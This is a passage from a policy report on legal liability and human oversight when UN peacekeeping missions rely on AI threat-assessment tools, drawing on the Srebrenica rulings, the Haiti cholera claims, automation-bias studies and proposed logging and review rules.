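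The court attributed everything up to 23:00 on 11 July to the UN. The Netherlands had kept the power to discipline and prosecute its soldiers, and its defence minister had said that casualties had to be avoided, but neither fact made the state liable for what the soldiers did. Liability required "effective control" of the particular conduct, which meant taking part in it and giving directions. Peacekeepers generally still act for the UN in law even when they break its orders. A government may therefore be able to punish a soldier without being liable to his victims, while the UN, which is legally responsible for him, can neither prosecute him nor be sued.

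The Netherlands had effective control only after 23:00, because by then the UN and the Dutch government had decided to evacuate the refugees and Dutchbat. The traders' families could use the phone call to the contingent's capital to make the same argument. Specific instructions to refuse the patrol would help them much more than general advice to avoid casualties. But the Dutch ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, including those whose contingents refused to leave the base in Juba.

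The court next considered what Dutchbat knew. The battalion's command was at fault if it "knew or reasonably ought to have known" of a real risk to the men's lives or physical safety and failed to take measures it could reasonably have taken. The judges had to allow for the pressure of war and for limited resources. They relied on reports that Dutch officers had received from their own soldiers. By the evening of 12 July, the officers were hearing of gross violence against the men. A lieutenant had seen the men's identity papers in a pile outside a house where Serb forces were holding them. Soldiers heard single shots during the night, and by the morning the command knew that nine bodies had been found. The court held that knowing of a real risk was enough, although one officer said it had been unclear whether all the men would die.

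Even so, it was not wrongful for Dutchbat to go on helping with the evacuation outside the base. The Serb forces could see the men there and would have taken them anyway, and Dutchbat's help kept women, children and elderly people from being crushed in the crowd. About 350 other men were inside the base, and the Serb forces did not know about them, according to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' summary of the ruling, *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019). Dutchbat could have told these men about the danger and let them choose to stay. It did not, and the court held the Netherlands liable for that failure.

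### How the court arrived at 10 percent

The court then had to decide what chance of survival the men had lost, since they would probably have died even if they had stayed on the base. The Serb forces would have inspected the base and found the men. Those forces heavily outgunned Dutchbat and could cut off its supplies. The UN could expect little air support, because air strikes in May had ended when the Serb forces took peacekeepers hostage. But the Serb commanders might not have risked the international outrage that an open attack on a UN base might have caused. Foreign governments might also have put enough pressure on them in time to save the men.

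The Court of Appeal had put the chance of survival at 30 percent, mainly because the Serb forces had so far left alone the UN troops in the base. The Supreme Court gave that fact little weight, because those forces had not yet had a reason to attack. It estimated the chance at 10 percent "in view of all of the circumstances" without making a calculation, and it would be hard to show that 5 or 15 percent was wrong.

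The Netherlands therefore has to pay 10 percent of the relatives' damages. A widow whose full loss was €100,000 would receive €10,000, compared with €30,000 under the Court of Appeal's ruling. If she had to prove that her husband would probably have lived, she would receive nothing. Because the 350 men were hiding together, most likely either nearly all of them would have escaped or nearly none, so the 10 percent figure does not mean that 35 would have survived.

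A court could treat a missed patrol in the same way. Suppose the patrol to the traders' town had a 60 percent chance of arriving before the attack and, if it did, a 50 percent chance of deterring it. The traders would then have lost a 30 percent chance of protection. The forecasting model's risk score is relevant to the earlier question of whether the mission should have known of the danger, but it is not part of this calculation. A lawyer could easily confuse the two questions. A court would need records of the outcomes of similar patrols to estimate the chance that this one would have worked, and few missions seem to keep such records in a usable form.

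The ruling came 24 years after the killings, and the court did not order payment to any of the claimants. The foundation could not claim money under Dutch law because it was an interest group, and the individual claimants were not relatives of men who had been evacuated from inside the base. Relatives of the 350 men had to claim separately. The court set no amounts, though Dawn's *Dutch state accepts partial liability for Srebrenica deaths* (2019) reported that the state had paid several survivors tens of thousands of euros in an earlier case.

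### The cholera claims in Haiti

The UN's own record on compensation is worse. In October 2010 peacekeepers arrived in Haiti from Nepal, where there had been a cholera outbreak. A contractor emptied the waste tanks at their camp, found the disposal pit full and dumped the sewage where it could flow into a river that people drank from. By May 2016 the UN had recorded 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections.

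In November 2011 some 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation, an apology, and investment in water and sanitation. They also asked it to set up the claims commission promised in its status-of-forces agreement with Haiti, according to IJDH (2020), the legal organisation that helped represent them. After 15 months the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable", because considering them would mean reviewing "political and policy matters". It then refused a mediator and a meeting.

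Philip Alston, the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, called this approach "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". Alston (2016), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, argued that the victims had an ordinary negligence claim, much like one against a company that lets its waste spread disease. The UN's negligence would include careless supervision of its contractor. By the same reasoning, the UN could be answerable for failing to test a supplier's software before relying on it.

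But the traders' families would probably have a weak claim even on Alston's reading. The UN had also rejected claims that it failed to protect people in Rwanda in 1994 and in Srebrenica, and he thought those cases were different from Haiti because they concerned the core of a mission's mandate and its operational judgement. An ignored warning is much closer to Srebrenica than to the sewage in Haiti. Someone who suffered when a mission leaked a witness's name, or when its troops raided the wrong house after a false alarm, would have a better case because they could say that the mission had caused the injury directly.

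The UN changed its position in August 2016, after journalists obtained a draft of Alston's report. In December, Ban apologised to the Haitian people, and the General Assembly recognised a moral responsibility to the victims, but the UN did not accept legal responsibility. It asked member states for $400 million in voluntary contributions and had received 2 percent of that by February 2017, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN Haiti cholera fund fails to draw pledges* (2017).

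Half of the money was for material assistance to those worst affected. The United Nations' *New approach to cholera in Haiti* (2017) considered paying the families of the dead, but records of the deaths were poor, and registering the families would have taken up to eight months and cost about $4.5 million. Officials also feared tension between bereaved families and the far larger number of people who had recovered, and thought donors were very unlikely to pay. They chose community projects instead. By the end of 2024, these projects had reached 43 communities, with work such as repairing water points and reopening a youth centre, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *UN Haiti Cholera Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

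By the end of 2025 the fund had received $21.9 million, none of it that year, and had 56 cents left, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). About $12.3 million, or 6 percent of the $200 million the UN wanted for the victims, had gone to the two agencies that ran the community projects. Some donors also paid for cholera treatment and prevention outside the fund.

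Individual payments would have been small. If the UN had spent $4.5 million of the $12.3 million on registration, about $820 would have remained for each of the roughly 9,500 deaths recorded by April 2017. But the lack of money was partly a result of the UN's legal position. If the UN had accepted the claims, it would have owed compensation, but instead payment depended on an appeal that most governments could ignore. In 2020 a group of UN rights experts said that development projects are "simply not a replacement for reparations", according to HaitiLibre's *The UN inaction deprives Haitian victims of cholera of justice*.

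### What inquiries and performance reviews can impose

Internal inquiries can establish what happened and recommend changes, but they can't convict a soldier or order a government to pay. They can also give the UN a reason not to pay. In 2011 a panel Ban had appointed traced Haiti's cholera outbreak to contamination of the river near the camp. The panel added that the outbreak came from a "confluence of circumstances", including poor sanitation, and was not the fault of any group or individual. The UN quoted this when it rejected the claims for compensation. Alston objected that the scientists on the panel had reached a legal conclusion without examining negligence. An inquiry into an AI failure could easily end the same way, because bad data, a faulty summary and a late patrol may all contribute.

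The UN can end a civilian's contract. It mostly depends on governments to discipline their own soldiers, though it can withhold payments for individual peacekeepers in proven cases of sexual abuse. In the passages on performance in its 2026 report, the UN special committee proposed no such financial penalty for ignoring a warning. It said that underperformance, including the unauthorised withdrawal of personnel, should have repercussions, and suggested keeping records that affect future deployments, especially for senior posts. Such a record might worry an ambitious officer, but a government that told its contingent to stay at base would lose little.

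Mission staff use the Comprehensive Planning and Performance Assessment System to assess progress against the tasks in their mandate. The committee wants the Secretary-General's reports to include clear indicators and coloured charts from this system. It also warned that numbers alone can't show whether a mission is making progress, and asked contributing countries to send people trained to collect and analyse the data.

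The system assesses whole missions, so a good overall figure can hide one contingent's failure to respond. Suppose a mission answers 80 of 100 alerts, with one contingent answering 78 of its 80 and another only 2 of its 20. The second contingent may be unwilling to go, or it may have no helicopters, and the total doesn't show which. Either way, civilians in its area have almost no protection.

The committee also said that "realistic threat assessments" should guide changes to how missions are organised. If a model underestimates the danger in a district and the mission closes its base there, civilians may die a year later. By then the officers involved may have left, and no single ignored alert would explain the deaths.

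### What a stored alert proves

A model timestamps its scores and alerts, so an investigator can prove more easily, and possibly within minutes, that a mission had a warning. In the Srebrenica cases, the judges had to work from soldiers' reports and witness statements, and the claimants spent years arguing over whether the mission had been warned.

But a mission can have an alert in its database without knowing of a real risk. In the earlier 500-locality example, the model flagged 29 places and armed groups attacked four of them. The Dutch court set no minimum probability for a "real risk", so it is unclear whether a 14 percent chance would count. Even if it did, the mission had only ten patrols for the 29 places. Commanders who could show how they chose among those places would have a reasonable defence, so they have a reason to want good records.

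The fear of blame that surrounded the UN's early-warning app could lead staff to share the most worrying alerts only by phone. Investigators can limit this by judging officers' decisions by what they could have known at the time, and by treating a missing record as a failure in itself.

A commander can also blame the software. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, warns that AI in military operations increases the risk that people abdicate responsibility and makes decisions harder to attribute. The warning concerns strikes, but a threat ranking can have a similar effect. If a threat to a town is missed, the commander can say that the town ranked only 14th, the analyst can say that the model produced the ranking, and the supplier can say that it never promised to catch every threat.

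The Dutch test offers a partial answer, because it concerns what a command knew or should have known from all its sources. If the liaison assistant's report was on file, it would still count even if the model gave a low score. A commander who saw only the model's output and had no practical way to read the report has a stronger excuse. Responsibility then moves up to whoever set up the system that way, who is often harder to identify.

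### What to log

To reconstruct the decision about the traders, an investigator would need:

- the liaison assistant's original report, with every translation and summary, which would reveal the missing deadline;
- the version of each model, the data it used, its score for the town and the cut-off for a warning;
- the full ranking, and the part of it that each officer opened, with times;
- the decision, the reasons for it and the patrols and aircraft available, even if the decision was to do nothing;
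- every order and refusal, along with any instruction from a contingent's capital and any request to the host State for permission;
- what happened afterwards, including deaths that came to light later.

The third item is easy to forget. If the duty officer's screen showed only the first ten places, it would be unfair to blame her for missing the 14th, and whoever designed the screen should have to explain that choice. Contributing countries probably won't let the UN record their calls with their own commanders, but the force commander can still write down that a contingent refused, when, and what reason it gave.

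The mission should keep a copy of the log outside its own offices, in a form that nobody can change without leaving a trace. The names of sources belong in a separate file, because an armed group could use the log to find the liaison assistant's contacts. The log would also have to last for decades, since the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on Srebrenica 24 years after the killings. Few suppliers will still have a model they sold that long ago. Unless the contract requires the supplier to preserve the model, nobody will be able to check why it ranked the town 14th.

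### What the families could ask for

The families of the 12 dead could first demand that the mission hold the inquiry or after-action review that UN policy requires when a mission should have acted on a threat. They could ask investigators to interview them, and ask the mission to share the findings with sources' names removed. A court can't force the UN to hand over its log, so it would help the families to keep their own record of whom they warned and when, if they can hide it safely.

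The families could also file a compensation claim with the UN and ask for a claims commission under the status-of-forces agreement. Judging by past cases, the UN would reject the claim as a matter of policy. The host State signed the agreement and could press for the commission, but it would have little reason to if its own soldiers were the attackers. The families could also demand that the government prosecute the killers.

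Victims in these cases have won judgments only against the contributing country. The families could ask its prosecutors to investigate the contingent commander and its government to disclose the advice it gave him. If that advice amounted to an order, they could sue for damages where the country's law allows it. They would need a lawyer there, probably for years, and each family should claim in its own name, given what happened to the foundation in the Netherlands. They could realistically expect the supplier only to correct the software, and only if the UN asked for it.

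## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Before the attack on the traders' town, an analyst could have opened the liaison assistant's report and found the deadline that the summary left out. Many rules on government software depend on someone making this kind of check. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made with no human involvement, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input.

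These oversight policies all assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green found that most research contradicts this, showing that people tend to reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. The policies can also create a false sense of security. Allegheny County in the United States, for example, argued that its child-welfare risk tool would do little unintended harm because staff were willing to use their own judgement.

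### Three jobs for a person

A person can check individual alerts, have the power to stop the system, or supervise its performance over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls these positions "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop", and describes how each can fail.

A duty officer in the mission's Joint Operations Centre might check each alert against the original reports before passing it on. This gives the closest control, but it is slow, and an officer with too many alerts will start approving them without checking them properly.

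The head of the centre might have the power to switch the model off. Suppose a fault records every incident several times, and one morning the model flags 300 of 500 localities. Somebody has to notice and then decide whether this is a fault or a real surge in violence, which would also look unusual. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also separates detecting an error from deciding whether to override the system. People watch less carefully after months without a fault. If the mission has cut its analysts, there may also be nobody to read the reports once the model is off.

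An analyst who supervises the model would compare its warnings with actual attacks every few months. The comparison could reveal that the model misses most threats in one language, a pattern a duty officer could not see from a single alert. However, it would come too late to help the people already attacked.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on a wrong alert, or to do nothing because no alert came.

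Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most.

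Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. If so, a short introductory course could make mission staff more trusting instead of more careful. But the study compared different people and did not train anyone. It also counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable people probably rests on a small group.

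In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

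Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right. The public got 52 percent, little better than chance, so they had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets did pay attention to quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That was only a description, though, and a supplier's exaggerated claims might have had the same effect.

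The opposite error, ignoring good advice, is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, but this figure is probably too high. It counts anyone who did not switch answers, and the number of rounds suggests that this includes people who were right from the start.

This error can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

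The more likely error in a mission may depend on how reliable the tool is. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has read 200 correct summaries may stop opening the originals, while one used to false alarms may dismiss a true warning.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that training reviewers and showing them confidence scores improve review in some studies but not in others. For certain tasks, people did better when they could choose only from a set of answers the system proposed. In a mission, that restriction would prevent reviewers from choosing any village the model had missed.

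No published experiment appears to have studied peacekeepers reviewing protection alerts. The aircraft studies come closest in subject, but their participants could check the advice by looking at a picture again, whereas a duty officer may have to phone three people to check a rumour.

### Reviewing a week of alerts

In the earlier 500-locality example, the model gave 4 true alerts and 25 false ones in a week and missed a fifth attack. If a reviewer rejects 60 percent of the false alerts and 25 percent of the true ones, 3 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. Precision rises from 14 percent to 23 percent (3 of 13), while recall falls from 80 percent to 60 percent (3 of 5).

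Review could not have raised recall, because the reviewer sees only the alerts and the fifth attack is in one of the 471 places that the model did not flag. To find it, somebody would have to read reports from those places too.

The review is worthwhile only when the mission has few patrols. Ten patrols sent to randomly chosen alerts would reach an average of 1.4 attacks without a review and 2.3 with one. With 22 or more patrols, the mission would reach more attacks by skipping the review, because it could visit most of the flagged places anyway.

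The reviewer's results depend on how well they can tell true alerts from false ones and on their threshold, which is how much evidence they want before passing an alert on. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, measures the two separately. The table shows how a reviewer of the same ability would do at different thresholds, averaged over many weeks.

| Review | True alerts kept | False alerts kept | Precision | Recall | Attacks ten patrols reach |
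|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 25 | 14% | 80% | 1.4 |
| Lenient | 3.5 | 15 | 19% | 70% | 1.9 |
| As in the example | 3 | 10 | 23% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Strict | 2.1 | 5 | 30% | 43% | 2.1 |

A mission that judged reviewers by precision would prefer the strict one, who discards almost half of the true alerts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the way an AI system presents its advice can shift people's thresholds even when their overall performance looks the same, and that expertise does not prevent this. A redesigned screen could therefore make a reviewer stricter without anyone noticing. Reviewers would do less damage if they moved doubtful alerts to the bottom of the list instead of deleting them, because the mission could check those alerts when a patrol was free.

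### What speed does to review

*Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], 2024) warns that commanders under pressure have little time to cross-check or challenge a system's output. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes someone who launches an attack based solely on such output as a "human rubber stamp". It adds that training data can quickly lose its value once a conflict begins, because each side tries to surprise the other. Reviewers may therefore have the least time to check a system's output when it is least reliable.

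The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 shows how fast targeting can now be. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and proposes targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in a month. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, but many teams were presumably working at once, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

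On that first day, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Sources involved in the US military's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it as a target. Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and no specialists in civilian harm assessed the site. Maven had also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

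Reviewers might not have saved the school even with more time if they had spent it rereading the same records. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but used a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff then reviewed the building several times, and nobody updated the database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. A peacekeeping mission runs a similar risk when its human rights findings are not entered in SAGE.

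Reviewers can also check the wrong thing. In 2019, during a US raid in the Syrian village of Barisha, an earlier version of Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it.

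A careful reviewer who follows the rules will still approve weak cases if commanders accept weak evidence. Early reports suggested that Israeli officers had only seconds to check each person the Lavender system flagged in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

### Why a protection alert is different

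An officer who is unsure about a proposed air strike can usually avoid killing the wrong people by refusing it. Refusing a doubtful warning of an attack on a village may leave its people to die, while accepting it usually only requires sending a patrol. An officer who has learned caution in targeting may therefore be too strict with such warnings. The mission should still demand more evidence if it plans to use force against the suspected attackers, or if its response could expose a source.

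The source of the time pressure also differs. In an air campaign, the attacking side often chooses the pace. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that forces that deliberately cut the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take legally required precautions. A mission can't choose when armed men will attack a market. If they have given the traders until the weekend, a review that ends on Monday has the same effect as a rejection. But unlike a completed missile strike, a patrol can be called back if the warning proves false, so the mission can start preparing one while an officer phones the town.

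Fear of blame may make reviewers more likely to reject alerts or more likely to pass them on. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the results are the same. This could tempt reviewers to reject an alert. Officers who expect an inquiry into every unanswered alert may instead pass on all of them, which protects the officers but leaves the commander with the original 29 alerts.

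### What reviewers need, and what missions can offer

An officer who spends 20 minutes on each of the week's 29 alerts needs less than ten hours a week. But checking 300 summaries a day at three minutes each would take 15 hours a day, so a mission with one reviewer could check only a sample, and none while that job is vacant.

The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the model. Suppose a liaison assistant records a villager's call in the local language, and the software translates and summarises it. A reviewer who doesn't speak the language can compare the summary only with the translation. If the translation failed to convey the threat, the summary will match it and look correct. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to call the liaison assistant, but some units have no one to call, as was true of the one near Walikale in 2010.

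Someone who knows the area may recognise that a market has emptied because of a funeral. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on models can displace this kind of judgement, though it is about air strikes and other attacks. Reviewers with local knowledge may also have local loyalties. A reviewer from a herding community may be too quick to dismiss a farmer's warning about herders, so it would help to have a colleague from another community check rejected alerts.

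Staff rotation makes it hard for reviewers to learn from mistakes. An officer who reviews alerts for 20 of the 500 localities and leaves after six months will see about 4 true alerts and 26 false ones. That is too few to learn which signs to trust, even if someone tells the officer how each case turned out. The next officer starts from nothing unless the mission's log includes the outcomes of past alerts.

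Reviewers must also be free to disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a system not harm a reviewer's career, and that training include cases where the system is known to be wrong. In a mission, a junior civilian may have to tell a colonel that the map in the morning briefing is wrong. The same person should be able to raise an alert about a village that the model ranked as safe.

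A mission could test its reviewers before relying on them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a suitable design from emergency medicine. Thirty-five care providers each decided how to treat 12 simulated patients against a countdown clock, some without AI, some with an AI summary, and some with a summary and a recommendation. A mission could run the same kind of test using old incident reports whose outcomes it knows, with mistakes planted in some of the summaries. It should include officers who have just arrived and people working in their second or third language, because they may be on duty when a real warning comes in.

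## What oversight of AI threat assessment would need

Even a duty officer who reviews alerts well depends on other people's earlier decisions, such as what the model is for, which languages it handles and what score triggers an alert. Oversight therefore has to begin before a mission gets the tool and continue after the mission closes. General UN rules cover parts of this, but none of the UN's published rules appears to deal specifically with models that assess threats to civilians.

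### The rules that exist

In September 2022 the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI across the UN system. They include a defined purpose, data protection, human oversight and accountability. People must be able to override a system, and as a rule they must not leave life-and-death decisions to it. A model that ranks villages by threat easily meets both requirements because a commander still decides where the patrol goes, but the commander can't override the ranking of a village that the system doesn't display.

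The Secretariat has fewer specific rules. The United Nations' list of formal rules for staff, *Secretary-General's Bulletins (SGBs)*, includes the 2024 data protection policy but nothing on AI. The Secretariat could still have an AI policy in another form, such as an administrative instruction.

The United Nations' *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025) made Microsoft's Copilot Chat the only free chatbot staff may use for work. They may enter confidential material but not strictly confidential material, and they must verify the output. The marking on a liaison assistant's report therefore determines whether a colleague may paste it into the chatbot. The guidance also lets UN offices pay for Copilot Studio, which teams can use to build AI "agents" on UN data with little programming. An operations centre could use it to build its own tool for ranking threats, though there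 is no public sign that any has.

The Secretary-General's 2026 review of peace operations was an obvious chance to go further. The Challenges Forum had urged that the review set out a vision for using technology and using it responsibly. The report is dated 22 July, but the Secretariat submitted it to member states only on 20 August, according to United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*. Six days later, Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that the UN must strengthen its missions "by closing our technology and capability gaps", according to the automatic transcript of United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*. He mentioned AI only once in that speech, in connection with autonomous weapons.

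It is unclear whether anyone will follow up on the UN's review of peace operations. The Institute for Security Studies' *UN Peace Operations Review May Struggle to Deliver for Africa* (2026) counts 15 priorities and 47 recommendations in the review, and warns that the new Secretary-General, who takes office in January 2027, may not focus on them. Chen's *A Start, Not an End* (2026) criticises the review for having no timelines or follow-up process.

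Member states have asked for one study of AI in missions. In paragraph 112 of its 2026 report, the special committee on peacekeeping requests a study of AI's risks and opportunities "in enhancing the safety and security of personnel". The request does not mention civilians. In the same paragraph, the committee asks for a briefing before its next session on the UN's digital strategy for peacekeeping and its plans for Unite Aware. The briefing is supposed to cover how technology helps missions carry out their mandates, so the Secretariat could use it to disclose any AI that missions use for protection.

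### What the Security Council has discussed

On 2 September 2026, the Security Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. A week later, the Center on International Cooperation reported that the Council still had no structured access to technical expertise and did not consistently consider AI in its work on individual countries. The Center thought a new formal body was unrealistic because the permanent members did not agree on one.

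The Council now has an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which the research organisation Security Council Report (2026) recommended in March. The group first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). As an informal group, it can't bind missions, but Council members could use it to learn what to ask for. For example, they could write a mandate that requires a mission to report how many attacks its model missed.

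When the Council returned to the subject on 24 November, Guterres warned that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability" and called for credible, independent oversight of AI risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The dangers he listed were AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods and an uncontrolled race for the technology. He was talking about governments, armed groups and companies, but a mission that relies on an AI threat ranking could also use it to avoid accountability.

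The UN discusses states' own military AI separately. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the first such meeting, held in Geneva in June. Neither these talks, which mainly concern armies, nor the committee concerned with peacekeepers' safety clearly covers missions' use of AI to protect civilians.

### Ten steps, in order of use

The table sets out an arrangement that would fill this gap. In the last column, "existing" means UN rules or practice already cover the step, "proposed" means someone has published the idea, and "inferred" means the step follows from the evidence on past failures.

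| Step | Who does it | Past failure it answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written purpose and impact assessment | The office that wants the tool, with outside approval | Haiti's analysts moved from analysis to choosing targets | Assessment existing for personal data; outside approval proposed |
| Tests by region and language | UN headquarters | Missions use radio software with no published error rates | Existing in research; inferred for missions |
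| Thresholds based on the cost of errors | Head of mission | In Walikale, clear warning signs did not lead to a strong response | Inferred |
| Independent review | Duty officer and liaison assistant | Reviewers of the Minab school relied on outdated records | Partly existing |
| More corroboration before force | Force commander and head of mission | Troops in Haiti fired on latrines they took for cells | Inferred |
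| A reason for each alert not acted on | Whoever decides not to act | Nobody logged the aid worker's call from Terrain camp | Inferred |
| Corrections from communities | Liaison assistants | Rohingya refugees got receipts they could not read | Inferred |
| Outside audit | UN inspectors | Missions did not report contingents' refusals | Existing, but not known for threat models |
| Power to switch the model off | Head of the operations centre | Headquarters reviewed the Haiti raids only afterwards | General principle existing; details inferred |
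| Plan for data at closure | Mission and headquarters | Mali's mission had six months to leave | Partly existing |

### Before a mission gets the tool

The office that wants the model would state its purpose in one sentence, such as producing the four-week risk estimate for each locality described earlier. It would then assess whom the output could harm, who could see it, and what would happen if the army or an armed group obtained it. It should also list the work that staff would stop doing once they had the tool. If liaison assistants visited fewer villages, for example, staff might lose the information needed to check the model.

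The 2024 data policy lets the head of that office carry out the assessment. Green, the critic of human-oversight policies cited earlier, proposed a stricter test. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would review both the justification and the evidence. A mission can't publish everything about its threat assessment, but it could be required to get approval from the UN's chief privacy officer and the mission's own POC adviser.

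Approval should come before the tool first uses mission data, even if nobody bought it, so that the rule also covers agents that staff build themselves. The headquarters team that maintains SAGE could enforce this by refusing access to the database until both people have signed.

### Testing the model and setting thresholds

Headquarters should run the main tests, because several missions would use the same software and few have analysts to spare. The results need to be broken down by region and language. Suppose armed groups carry out 260 attacks in a year and the model flags 208 of them in advance, a recall of 80 percent. In districts that use the main language, it flags 187 of 220 attacks, or 85 percent. In other districts, it flags only 21 of 40, or about 53 percent.

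That second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 40 attacks. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 68 percent, which is still well below 85 percent. With only eight attacks, the interval would be too wide to support a conclusion, and the testers would need several years of data. Until they had it, the mission should treat the model as untested in that language.

Testers should also compare the model with a map of the past 12 months' incidents, using the same number of patrols for each. If the map leads patrols to as many attacks as the model does, the mission should use the map, which costs less and is easier to question.

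The mission then has to choose how likely an attack must be before it responds. If *p* is the probability of an attack, *b* the benefit of responding to a real one and *c* the harm of responding to a false alarm, the mission should respond when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is when *p* is above *c* / (*b* + *c*).

| Response | Benefit if the attack is real (*b*) | Harm if it is not (*c*) | Respond above |
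|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call to the village | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Patrol | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Planned force against the suspected attackers | 1 | 4 | 80% |

These values are invented, and only the ratio within each row matters. The benefit assigned to a patrol has to allow for the chance that it arrives late or deters no one. A phone call can also do harm by exposing the person who answers.

The head of mission should set the ratios in writing, with advice from the protection of civilians adviser and the force commander. Otherwise the supplier's default setting will determine how many missed attacks the mission accepts. The mission should estimate the probabilities from its own records of what followed earlier alerts with similar scores, because a model's risk estimates can be badly wrong.

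Even with a threshold, a mission can have more alerts that justify a patrol than patrols to send. In the earlier 500-locality example, the week's 29 alerts have an average 14 percent chance of being right. That is enough to justify a patrol, but the mission has only ten patrols. It should send them where they could prevent the most harm, which may not be where an attack is most likely.

### When an alert arrives

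The duty officer needs at least one piece of information that did not pass through the model, for example from a call to a liaison assistant or a recent patrol's own account. Many missions' operations centres already try to corroborate reports, but two reports are not independent if they came from the same person, or if one officer copied another's database entry.

The amount of corroboration the mission needs should depend on its planned response. An alert alone can justify a call, if the call is safe for the person who answers, or a patrol, if one is free. Before planning force against suspected attackers, commanders should have at least two independent sources besides the model, including someone who has seen the place recently and can say whether civilians are there. In Haiti, a resident could have told the troops that the cubicles were latrines. The two-source rule would not apply to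 peacekeepers who see an attack under way, because they no longer need a forecast.

If the mission does not act on an alert, whoever made that decision should record why. A short menu would be enough, with choices such as "no patrol available", "judged false", "contingent refused", "host State refused" and "risk to a source", plus room for one sentence. The totals would be useful even without an inquiry. A mission that judged most of its unanswered alerts false needs a better model, while one that had no patrols to send needs vehicles or troops.

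### Corrections, audits and the off switch

People in a village may know that an entry about them is wrong, but the mission can't just show them its files, because an entry may reveal who gave the information. Liaison assistants could instead ask general questions at meetings they already hold, such as who controls the road and whether the school is open, and take corrections by phone. The United Nations committee called in 2026 for more women translators to work with victims of sexual violence. Women translators would also help with corrections, since some women will not correct a record through a male interpreter.

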